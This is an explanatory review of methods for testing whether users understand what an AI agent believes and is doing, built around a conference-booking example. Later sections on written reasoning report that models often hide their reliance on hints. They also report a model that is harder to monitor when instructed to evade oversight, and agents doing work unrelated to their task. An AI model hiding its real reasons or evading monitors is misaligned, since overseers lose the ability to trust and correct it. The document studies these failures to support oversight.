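# Measuring whether users can reconstruct an AI agent's beliefs and situation

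## What does it mean to know an AI agent's beliefs and situation?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, acting on its surroundings and reacting to what it finds. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text. The model writes out an action, such as opening a web page, editing a file or filling in a form. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. People give such agents tasks that take minutes or hours, turn to something else, and come back to approve, correct or continue the work.

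Researchers can test whether a returning user knows what the agent has been doing and on what assumptions. They question users and check their answers against a record, interview them, ask them to predict the agent's next move, or time how long they take to catch up. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed most of these methods for pilots, robot operators and drivers of partly automated cars. Research on language-model agents is much newer and borrows heavily from that field.

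This worry is older than AI agents. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that engineers automate a job because a machine does it more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine's work. An unskilled supervisor would not know what to look for, and would be of little use if she had to take over.

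### A conference trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to book her travel to a conference. The agent searches the web, opens the conference's page for last year, and reads there that the event starts on a Tuesday. This year it starts on Monday. Working from the wrong date, the agent puts a flight on hold that lands on Monday evening and starts comparing hotels, one of which it plans to book next. It must ask before paying for anything. After an hour the user comes back, and this is what she would have to reconstruct:

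| Item | Right answer on her return | A plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get her to the conference in time for the opening | Find the cheapest trip that week |
| Completed steps | One flight on hold, unpaid | One flight booked |
| Current action | Comparing hotels near the venue | Waiting for her |
| Belief and its source | The event starts on Tuesday, from last year's page | The event starts on Monday, from this year's page |
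| Uncertainty | Whether she wants to stay the last night; no doubt about the date | The date still needs checking |
| Next step | Book a hotel from Monday night | Pay for the flight |
| Limits on action | Must ask before paying, but not before placing a hold | Must ask before every step |

To test the belief row, a study has to ask when the agent thinks the conference starts (Tuesday), not just when it actually starts (Monday). A user who remembers the correct date may get the agent's belief wrong because she assumes it has the same date she does. A study that asked only about the conference would measure her knowledge of the world. The uncertainty row presents a different problem because the agent has no doubt about the date, so a user who looks only at what it has flagged as doubtful will not find the mistake.

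Human-factors researchers have drawn up similar lists for automation in general. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, is the researcher most closely associated with this line of work. Her conference talk *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019) lists what an operator needs to understand about a system: what it knows and does not know about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will or can do in the near future, and the limits of its performance. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, compared several such lists and found general agreement on current state, goals, plans and progress. Some lists also included the raw data that the system had taken into account (last year's web page would be an example), so that people could spot its limits or biases.

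People who build language-model agents have arrived at much the same list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's internal state into its current plan, the actions it has started but not yet had results from, and its beliefs, and treats progress through the subtasks separately. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running across sessions, adds open commitments, authority to act and irreversible effects. In the trip example, the hold is a commitment, the payment rule limits the agent's authority, and a non-refundable ticket would be hard to undo. The survey lists stale commitments as a typical failure, which would occur here if the agent's notes still listed the flight as held after the airline had released the seat.

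### In what sense an agent believes something

Saying that the agent believes the conference starts on Tuesday means that it treats this as true when it acts. It picks a flight that lands on Monday evening, and would have picked an earlier one if it had read the right page. The belief can be false, and calling it a belief leaves open whether the agent is conscious. Researchers in this area commonly limit their terms in this way. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, say that an agent "understands" only to describe the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. The National Academies committee gives a similar warning about AI "self-awareness", by which it means a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities.

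This usage has a technical origin. *FlowState* (2026) explains that when an agent cannot observe the whole state of the world, a belief state condenses its history of actions and observations into what it needs for its current decision. Each new action and observation updates the belief state, which is classically a probability distribution. Before opening any page, the agent might spread its probability over several possible starting days. On reading "Tuesday", it multiplies the probability of each day by the chance of reading "Tuesday" if that day were the right one, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. An agent that assumed the page was this year's would wrongly become nearly certain of Tuesday, while one that allowed for out-of-date pages would keep some probability on Monday.

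Language-model agents store their beliefs in more varied forms. Among the systems that *Beyond Memory* (2026) reviews, some do filter weighted hypotheses in this Bayesian manner, while others repeatedly rewrite a summary in ordinary language or keep audited records of requirements, artifacts and facts. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes a state made up of task constraints, facts and hypotheses, work items and a coarse phase such as gathering information or acting. The model can link an entry to the observation behind it, which would help the traveller by taking her from "starts Tuesday" straight to last year's page. But the labels only organize the state, so a date filed under "facts" can still be wrong. The model also writes out only what has changed at each step, so a wrong date would presumably remain until a new observation prompted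 a revision.

Under this functional definition, an agent's notes and actions can indicate different beliefs. If its notes give the date as Monday but it searches for Tuesday flights, someone has to decide which counts as its belief. Establishing what the agent believes is therefore a research problem in itself, and researchers have to solve it before they can grade users' answers.

### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

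Human-factors researchers have a name for a person's knowledge of what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next: situation awareness. Endsley's definition of 1988, which the National Academies committee adopts, divides it into three levels. In the travel case they look like this:

1. Perception: the user notices that the agent has put a flight on hold.
2. Comprehension: she realizes that this flight lands after the conference has opened, because the agent took its date from last year's page.
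3. Projection: she expects the agent to book a hotel from Monday night, one night too late, and then to stop and ask her for payment.

A user can easily reach the first level and get no further. She can read a status line in a second, but she has to combine the arrival time, the agent's date and the real date to see that the held flight is useless. Projection also requires her to know the plan and the payment rule.

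Uncertainty can arise at every level. In a model summarized by the National Academies committee, Endsley and Debra Jones distinguish uncertainty about the data, about how the system combines and classifies them, about its projections, and about whether the chosen course of action will have the desired result. The stale page is a fault in the data, but the user encounters it as uncertainty about whether to pay for this flight, and she has to trace that uncertainty back to the page.

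### The task, the agent and the team

Users can also be aware of different things. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes awareness of the taskwork, of the agent and of the teamwork. Taskwork awareness includes knowing that the conference starts on Monday and that flights are filling up. Agent awareness includes knowing that the agent has Tuesday as its date. Teamwork awareness includes knowing that the agent searches and places holds while the user approves payments, and knowing when one is waiting for the other. A regular at this conference might know everything about the event and still not know that a hold is running out while the agent waits for her approval.

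The National Academies committee points out that it is not enough for some members of a team to know something if the member who needs it does not. Here the user knows the date, but the agent is choosing the flights. It also does not help much that both could open this year's page. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that shared access to information does not guarantee a shared basis for action, because goals and plans can stay on file while their significance changes. Their argument concerns present-day agents in long, asynchronous work. It draws on two qualitative studies of teams and on the researchers' own experience. One study followed four members of a scientific team through interviews, five observed working sessions and chat transcripts. None of this evidence came from a scored test of what anyone knew about an agent, and Lindley and colleagues offer the cases as illustrations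 of a framework that has not yet been tested prospectively.

### Knowing the system and knowing the moment

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works. It changes slowly, while knowledge of the agent's current state goes out of date with every step it takes. The two support each other, but a user can have one without the other.

A user who has worked with the travel agent for months knows that it tends to accept the first plausible page it finds, that it never pays without asking, and that its holds lapse after a day. She has a good mental model of the agent, but when she comes back to it she still doesn't know whether it has found a flight. A newcomer who reads a status panel carefully can recite every entry in it, including the Tuesday start. He knows the agent's present state and its belief, but he doesn't know that the agent never goes back to check a source, so he has no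 reason to expect the mistake to last until the hotel booking.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a case of pilots lacking a mental model of software on their aircraft. Boeing had added the software to smooth out differences between the new aircraft and earlier 737s, but Hollnagel and Dekker recount that neither pilots nor airlines learned that it existed. In two fatal accidents, the software took over and pushed the aircraft into a dive. The pilots could perceive the dive but had no idea of a component that could cause it. This is accident history from aviation, not a measurement of what the pilots knew.

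Whether a fact belongs to the user's mental model or to their awareness of the current situation can change. The National Academies committee observes that when the division of labour between person and machine was fixed, people could learn it once and keep it as part of their mental model. When roles change during the work, people have to track them like any other part of the present state. Users would also have to track the payment rule if they could switch it off halfway through. Developers also change the systems themselves, sometimes weekly, which makes a previously accurate mental model slightly wrong. Designers therefore support the two kinds of knowledge differently. In Endsley's account, displays show the present and near future, while explanations, which mostly cover past events, help users build mental models.

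### The itinerary, the feeling of being informed, and trust

Understanding an agent's output is different from understanding its beliefs and situation. Suppose the agent delivers an itinerary with a flight, hotel and prices. The user can memorize every detail without knowing where the date came from. She could also know the agent's whole search history and not notice that the hotel is on the wrong side of town. A test about the itinerary measures knowledge of the output, so it can't replace a test about the agent.

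A user's feeling of being informed is even weaker evidence. A user who rates her understanding at six out of seven is giving her opinion of what she knows, and that opinion can rise without her learning anything. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations from automated systems raised trust even when they gave people no meaningful new information. Those studies predate today's language-model agents, and the effect they found was on trust, which is an attitude. Still, agents that produce fluent explanations at every step have many opportunities to produce the same effect.

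Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in each case. The traveller might be right to trust the agent to compare fares but not to trust dates it took from undated pages. The same level of trust would be wrong for one of these tasks. Calibration therefore seems to require knowledge of the agent, but experiments are needed to test whether better knowledge leads to better-calibrated trust in practice.

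### Is situation awareness a real thing?

Some human factors researchers do not accept the concept of situation awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that explanations of this type replace one label with another, cannot be falsified, and get applied to situations they were never meant for. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, an editorial introducing a debate on the concept, restate the objection that it is circular, since an operator's error is explained by her loss of situation awareness and the error is then the evidence that she had lost it. Dekker later also objected on moral grounds that using the term blames an individual and excuses the design of the system. Endsley replied that the concept is valid, distinct from related concepts and useful for diagnosing bad design, and that using it implies no blame. Salmon, Walker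 and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, argued that situation awareness is lost by systems rather than by people.

Inferring what someone knew from the accident itself is circular. A researcher can avoid this by asking the person directly and checking the answer against a record. Knowledge and outcome are then separate observations, and the researcher can test whether they are related. The traveller may know that the agent has the wrong date and approve the flight by accident, or she may know nothing and refuse it because of the price. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, where situation awareness predicted performance. That is encouraging, but the count is hard to interpret without the studies that found no such relationship, and it doesn't show how well a user's knowledge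 of a language-model agent predicts anything.

A harder objection to answer comes from Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whom Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote. They thought it futile to try to determine the most important contents of situation awareness, because what any piece of data means depends on its context. But somebody has to choose the questions for every test of a user's knowledge. In the travel case, the test should ask about the starting date, but only because the agent got it wrong. If the agent had misread the city instead, a question about the date would have made the user seem well informed even though she was going to the wrong airport.

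## How can researchers establish what the agent itself believes?

A researcher needs an answer key to mark a user's answers. The date the organizers published is the key for questions about the conference, but not for questions about what the agent believes.

### Two questions about one date

Suppose the researcher asks the returning traveller both when the event starts (Monday) and when the agent thinks it starts (Tuesday). Leaving the other days of the week aside, she can answer in four ways:

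| Her answer about the event | Her answer about the agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | She knows the date and knows that the agent has it wrong |
| Monday | Monday | She knows the date and assumes that the agent does too |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | She has adopted the agent's error, or made the same mistake on her own |
| Tuesday | Monday | She is wrong on both; perhaps she remembers that the dates differ and has swapped them |

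The user who answers Tuesday to both questions is right about what the agent believes, but she may know nothing about the agent. If she believes that the event starts on Tuesday and assumes that the agent agrees with her, her answer about the agent is correct by accident. The user who answers Monday to both questions makes the same assumption, and she gets the agent's belief wrong only because her own date is correct. A study that asked only about the agent would therefore rate the mistaken user above the one who knows the date. It helps to ask where the agent got its date, because a user who names last year's page has probably not just assumed that the agent agrees with her.

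Marking both questions against the published date would be worse. A user who answered Monday twice would get full marks, while a user who had spotted the agent's mistake would lose a mark. If the agent had read the right page, both questions would have the same answer, and the researcher couldn't tell whether a user knew what the agent believed or had made a lucky assumption. The informative questions are about things the agent has wrong or has not found out, and the researcher has to know what those are before marking the answers. One way is to plant the mistake, for example by running the agent on a copy of the web where only last year's page turns up. The researcher then controls what the agent reads, but still has to find out what the agent concluded from it.

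### Agents whose beliefs are variables

In a programmed agent, a researcher can often read the belief directly. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot whose belief state is a list of objects, each with a type and a location. In a simulated house where most of the objects had moved, the researchers scored the robot's list and a simulated resident's beliefs separately against the true locations. This separates the robot's errors from the resident's, much as the two travel questions do. The study aimed to have the robot infer what the person knew, so nobody had to say what the robot believed.

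Even a readable list needs some interpretation. When nothing in the house had moved, the recorded locations were still off by up to a quarter of a metre per object, which Kolb and colleagues attribute to the simulator. Anyone marking answers about this robot would have to decide how large an error counts as a false belief. The list also omits anything the programmers did not store as a variable. In one demonstration, the robot gives a language model the objects whose locations the person seems to have wrong. The model picks out those that matter for a task such as making a sandwich, but no variable records why it picks them.

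### What the agent read and did

A language-model agent usually has no variable for the start date, but researchers can use its text history, which software can log, and the trace it shows the user. The trace records the agent's steps, stated reasons and tool calls (requests to other programs). From these records, researchers can establish that the agent opened last year's page and then searched for flights landing on Monday evening.

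*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's own log can miss. The log records nothing smaller than a single action, so if the agent runs a script, the log contains the command but not the files the script opened or the sites it contacted. Some providers also encrypt the model's reasoning. Bühler and colleagues therefore record the agent from outside, at the operating-system level, where they can see every program started, file opened and host contacted. They tested this on 77 tasks, running each three times. A user who knew only that the output was correct would have known rather little about how the agent produced it. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and got its result without using the developers' guidance in 17%.

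Researchers still need the agent's own log alongside the outside record. In one example from Bühler and colleagues, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. It opened the bibliography and a guidance document together, but the software cut the output short. An operating-system record would show that the agent had opened both files, but only the agent's log shows that part of their text did not reach the model at that step.

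Text that reaches the model may still have no effect. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that observes a knife on a table and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. So a log shows only what the agent had the chance to believe. The agent's actions narrow down what it did believe, but rarely to one possibility. For example, an agent that chooses a flight landing on Monday evening may not know that the event starts that day, or it may know and care more about the fare than about the opening session.

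### Plans and written beliefs

Many agents write themselves a plan, which is good evidence of what the agent intended to do when it wrote it, but the plan can go out of date quickly. One type of agent that Wang and colleagues tested reasons only at the first step and then acts without writing any further thoughts, so its plan would not include anything it learns later. A plan can also omit the belief it is based on. "Book a hotel from Monday night" is consistent with the agent having the wrong date, but does not show where the agent got that date or how sure it is of it.

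In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that uses one model to write down its beliefs and another to choose its actions. The first model keeps a list of short claims about the environment and labels each as confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. After every observation, it rewrites the list using the goal, the previous list and the new observation. The second model sees the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the full history. In the text adventure games used for the main tests, the list covers the agent's location, the connections between rooms, the state of objects, what the agent is carrying and its progress on sub-goals. The list must not contain plans. A travel agent built this way might carry the line "the event starts on Tuesday: confirmed", from which a researcher could read both the agent's belief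 and its lack of doubt.

Such a list makes a better answer key than ordinary notes because the acting model learns about earlier steps only through the list. An ordinary agent can ignore its notes and act on its full history. The acting model may still ignore some lines of the list, however. When Singh and colleagues trained a version with only two labels, confirmed and unknown, average success across three games fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with one small model and from 72.8% to 68.3% with another. The finer labels apparently helped overall, but this does not show that a particular label determined a particular action.

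Singh and colleagues also checked how well the labels matched the facts. They converted the labels to probabilities and computed a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, with another language model judging what was true. Lower scores are better, and a system that always assigned 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. The paper describes the final score as well below 0.25, but 0.28 is higher than 0.25. Part of the trouble may be the conversion, which treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, so admitting ignorance about a true claim is penalized as much as denying it. An answer key doesn't need to be well calibrated, though, because it has to include the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly believes that Tuesday is confirmed, the key should include "Tuesday: confirmed".

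### Asking the agent

Most agents keep no such list, so researchers ask them. Wang and colleagues did this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent reads about and acts on in text. They collected 100 cases in which the agent's reasoning had ignored what it had just observed. To each history they added a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, and read off the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the facts, so they subtracted the same difference measured without any history:

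belief = (score for yes − score for no, with the history) − (score for yes − score for no, without it)

Where the true answer was "no" they reversed the sign, so that a positive value always meant a correct belief.

Wang and colleagues asked before the agent acted, after it acted but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. At first the agents favored neither answer. Once they had acted, they strongly favored the wrong one, as if the action had already turned out as expected. Seeing the actual result moved them a little, but they still favored the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Losing the observation in a long history does not fully explain it, because 95% of the cases still showed it when they cut the history to the last two turns. So if the travel agent opened this year's page while looking for hotels, it might well go on working from Tuesday.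 A researcher therefore cannot fill in the key from the last page the agent opened, and has to note the moment to which each entry applies, since these beliefs changed within a single step.

To check their method, Wang and colleagues compared the elicited answers with the thought that the agent wrote next, in 100 sampled cases. The elicited answer matched the thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". This agreement is close, but both outputs came from one model reading the same history. A model could base both on what is usually true of kitchens, for instance, while something else determined its next action.

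Another of their experiments tests the link between beliefs and actions more directly. When they added a correct description of the household to the history, the elicited beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded markedly more often. This would be expected if false beliefs were causing the failures, but the added text could also have improved the answers and the actions separately. The trained agents in the study ran on models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the study involved no human users.

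### Written reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This gives reasons as well as conclusions, but it can serve as a key only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information in the prompt should reach the answer through the written reasoning, without a shortcut around it. Researchers test for shortcuts by adding a misleading hint to the prompt. In a typical failure, the answer changes to match the hint while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. In the travel case, the agent could settle on Tuesday because the user wrote that she was free from that day,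 but cite the web page as its reason.

Faithfulness varies with the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: having another model read the text so far, forcing the original model to answer at once, and using an activation probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. On their measure of mismatch, where zero means that the text and the internal answer develop together, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easy questions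 and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning on hard questions still lagged somewhat behind its internal answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports from earlier studies that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Reading a date off a page is easy, so an agent may not need written reasoning to do it. If the pattern carries over from multiple-choice questions to agents, which none of these studies tested, an agent's written deliberations about the date would be among the less trustworthy parts of its trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites work suggesting that visible outputs, which are what the user sees, can be less faithful than internal reasoning traces.

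Asking the model to justify its steps does not seem to help much. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the experimenters told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary as it judged the sentiment of 100 texts. It wrote an average of 17.6 steps with this instruction and 12.3 without it, but the measured necessity of the steps hardly changed (15.4% with the instruction and 14.1% without).

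A better test, described in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), is to change the factor that the model's reasoning called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For the trip, researchers could rerun the agent from a saved copy of its history, edited so that the page gives Monday as the starting day. If the agent now looks for earlier flights, its choice depended on the date on the page. If it does not, its stated reason was probably not the real one. Researchers would have to repeat the test several times, because the same agent can behave differently from run to run.

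Written reasoning may also become a poorer source as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests in which testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so we cannot infer from it how faithfully Astra reasons about a user's flights. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported a related worry about Astra's looped architecture, which reuses parts of the network before producing text. The experts it interviewed were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps.

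### Reading the model's internal activity

Activation probes do not rely on the model to state its beliefs, but they are laborious to build. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on a large set of questions with four possible answers each. Simple probes that used one point in the text performed near chance, and only a version that combined information from many points worked. To probe a travel agent's belief about a date, researchers would need many comparable runs with known outcomes. They would also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies selling closed models do not usually give. Finding "Tuesday" with a probe would show that the information was present in the model, but would not show that the agent was acting on it.

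In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) both read and altered models' internal activity. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a pattern of activity makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later, on average over a thousand prompts. When they asked a Claude model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

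One of their experiments shows that a model's answers and actions can draw on different information, so asking an agent what it believes may not be enough. For example, an agent could tell a researcher that a booking is for Monday but make it for Tuesday. In the experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. Because the intervention was artificial, the experiment does not show how often a model's answers and actions conflict in ordinary use.

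Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect and approximate. In its basic form, it detects only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and it produces a list of words rather than statements. If "Tuesday" is on the list, it could refer to the start of the conference, a hotel night or just a word in the text. A word's absence is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, although no numbers appeared on the list. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked it for the width.

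### Which answers to mark

Since every source can fail, a researcher should mark only those items on which independent records agree, and report the rest as unscorable. Records are independent when a fault in one would not carry over to the other. An agent's answer and its next written thought therefore count as one record, while its answer and the airline's booking system count as two. For the conference trip, the sorting might come out like this:

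| Item | Evidence | Mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| The flight is on hold and unpaid | The agent's log and the airline's record agree | Yes |
| The agent has Tuesday as the start date | It says so when asked, and reruns with the page changed to Monday lead it to earlier flights | Yes |
| The agent has no doubt about the date | Its notes express none, but when asked it says that it is "fairly sure" | No |
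| It will book a hotel next | The plan says so, and nearly all reruns from the same point do it | Yes |
| It chose this flight for the fare | Only its written reasoning says so | No |

Completed steps will nearly always satisfy the rule, but the agent's doubts and reasons often will not, and a supervisor particularly needs to know these. A study that drops them without saying so will make its users look better informed than they are, so it should report how many items it left unmarked and of what kind.

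## How do questions put during a task measure understanding?

Once researchers know which facts about the agent they can score users on, they have to choose when to ask. A traveller questioned after her trip has gone wrong already knows there was a problem with the dates, and will find it hard to say what she knew an hour earlier. Human-factors researchers therefore interrupt the task and ask their questions while the outcome is still undecided. Their best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley invented in the 1980s for military pilots.

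### Freezing the task

Endsley describes the procedure in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), conference proceedings that she edited with Daniel Garland. Before the test, researchers interview experts and break the job down into goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. For the traveller, one decision is whether to approve the flight. She needs to know when it lands (perception), whether that is early enough for the opening (comprehension) and what the agent will do once she approves (projection). Researchers write at least one question for each need, and the pool of questions should cover everything she would normally attend to.

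During the session, a computer stops the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and shows questions drawn from the pool. Endsley encourages participants to guess when they are unsure, because people also rely on default assumptions when they make real decisions. After the questions, the displays come back and the task continues. The computer stores the true state of the simulation at the freeze, and the researcher marks each answer right or wrong against it. Numerical answers get some tolerance, so a pilot's answer for ground speed may count as right even if it is 10 miles per hour off. If the computer does not hold the answer, an expert who has seen all the information supplies it. A skipped question counts as wrong.

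If participants could predict when the task would freeze, they would prepare for it. If the questions covered only the feature under study, participants would attend to that feature and neglect others, which could look like an improvement in awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends three to five practice rounds and no freeze in the first three minutes. After that, it recommends freezing the task at least two or three times, three to six minutes apart, and asking 10 to 15 questions in each pause of no more than two minutes.

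Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, as they report in Garland and Endsley. They asked about trends rather than readings, for example whether the level in a tank was rising, steady or falling. They had 105 questions, covering 35 quantities in the past, present and future, and drew 12 of them at each freeze. An operator who reports a change in everything will catch every real change, so they also counted false alarms, which are reports of a change where nothing had happened, and compared them with the changes reported correctly. Both ideas would suit a person returning to an agent, because knowing what has changed is more useful to them than knowing the exact fare.

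The freeze needs some adapting because the traveller is not watching the agent. Researchers could pause the agent at a random point in the hour, call her back, give her a fixed time with the trace, and then hide the trace and ask her the questions. This is easy if the agent is working on simulated websites, but on the real web the hold on the flight would keep running down during the pause.

### Adapting the questions to AI systems

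*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) applies Endsley's three levels to an AI system. The user should know what the system did or decided, why it did so in terms of its goals and constraints, and what it will do next or would do in different circumstances. The paper then proposes a test like SAGAT that covers only the system's behaviour.

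The first description of the framework uses the example of a rover exploring another planet under the supervision of an engineer and a scientist. Researchers would freeze a simulated mission and ask the engineer for the rover's battery level, the power it needs to reach the next stop, and whether the battery will last through both the drive and the scientific work that follows. The scientist's job is to judge how the rover has classified a rock, so she would get different questions. Two people supervising the same agent may therefore need different tests.

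SAFE-AI proposes a way to test explanations but reports no data for its rover example. The example's battery questions have a single right answer only if the rover reads its battery correctly. Otherwise, the researcher needs a separate answer key for what the rover believes.

### Eight questions for the traveller

For the conference trip, a set of questions might look like this. The right answers hold for the moment when she comes back.

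| Subject and level | Question | Right answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (comprehension) | What is the agent trying to achieve? | Get you there in time for the opening | Find the cheapest trip; find the shortest journey; keep to a fixed budget |
| Progress (perception) | What has the agent done about the flight? | Put it on hold, unpaid | Booked and paid for it; chosen it but not reserved it; cancelled it |
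| Belief (perception) | On which day does the agent think the conference starts? | Tuesday | Sunday; Monday; Wednesday |
| Source (comprehension) | Where did the agent get that day? | Last year's conference page | This year's page; your instructions; an email from the organizers |
| Uncertainty (perception) | What do the agent's notes list as undecided? | Whether you want to stay the last night | The starting day; the airport; the length of the conference |
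| Next step (projection) | What will the agent do next if you say nothing? | Book a hotel from Monday night | Book a hotel from Sunday night; pay for the flight; wait for you |
| Obstacle (projection) | What will the agent do if the airline drops the hold? | Place a new hold without asking | Ask you first; pay for the seat at once; stop working |
| Limits (mental model) | Which action needs your permission? | Paying | Placing a hold; comparing hotels; none |

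The wrong options are mistakes that a user might make. For example, someone who picks "booked and paid for it" has mistaken a hold for a purchase. The uncertainty question covers only the agent's notes, because the evidence about its other doubts was too mixed to score. Researchers would take the answer to the obstacle question from reruns with the hold removed. The question about limits tests the user's mental model, because the payment rule stays the same throughout.

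She also has to say when the conference actually starts, but not right after the question about the agent's belief, because asking about the same date twice in a row would suggest that the answers differ.

### Guessing and small numbers

Suppose the traveller answers 12 questions with four options each and gets 9 right. Some of these may be lucky guesses. If she knows a share *s* of the answers and picks at random among *k* options for the rest, the share *p* that she gets right will on average be

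p = s + (1 − s)/k

Solving this for *s* gives the usual correction for guessing:

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With p = 9/12 = 0.75 and k = 4, the corrected score is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. This matches a user who knew eight of the twelve answers and guessed the other four, getting one right.

People who don't know what an agent believes seldom guess at random, however. On a test made up mostly of things the agent has wrong, a user who always assumes that it is right could score below chance, and 1 correct answer out of 12 gives a corrected score of −0.22. Researchers should report such a score instead of rounding it up to zero, because it suggests a consistent wrong assumption. The correction takes off too little for a user who can rule out two of the four options, because she has an even chance of guessing right.

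Twelve answers are also very few. A researcher can show this with a 95% Wilson interval, a range for a proportion that remains usable in small samples. For *n* answers and z = 1.96 it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 out of 12, the interval is (0.910 ± 0.293)/1.320, or about 47% to 91%. After the correction for guessing, the limits are 0.29 and 0.88, so the traveller may know less than a third of what the test covers or nearly all of it. With the same success rate on 48 questions, the uncorrected interval would narrow to 61% to 85%. These calculations assume independent answers, an assumption that fails when several questions depend on the starting date. Endsley found 30 to 60 answers to each question adequate for each design under comparison, which in practice requires pooling answers across participants and freezes.

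Researchers should also report the three levels separately. If one user gets three out of four questions right at every level, and another gets all the perception and comprehension questions right but only one projection question, both score 9 out of 12. Yet the second user knows what the agent has done and why, but will be surprised by what it does next. A new display could likewise improve perception and harm projection without changing the total. Four questions per level are too few to show much about a single user, as the confidence interval for 1 out of 4 runs from about 5% to 70% and the one for 4 out of 4 from 51% to 100%. Separate scores become informative when enough people have answered.

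### When the user can look things up

A question put with the trace hidden might test memory more than awareness. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, raise this objection to freezes in general, and add that failing to recall an inconspicuous detail doesn't necessarily mean poor awareness. But in Endsley's early experiments, participants could still answer five or six minutes into a freeze without signs of forgetting, and in her later review of the literature she found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. It is therefore unlikely that SAGAT scores just reflect good memory. However, the traveller may choose not to memorise the hotel prices because she can look them up in the trace whenever she needs them.

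The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, measures awareness by how quickly a person correctly answers questions during a task. Francis Durso and colleagues developed it for air traffic controllers, and Salmon, Stanton and colleagues describe the procedure in *Situation Awareness Measurement*. The controller's telephone rings while the task continues and the displays stay on. The time he takes to pick it up measures his workload. The researcher then asks a question, such as which of two aircraft is higher, and times his answer. A controller with both altitudes in mind can answer at once, one who knows where to look needs a moment longer, and one who has lost track of the traffic has to search.

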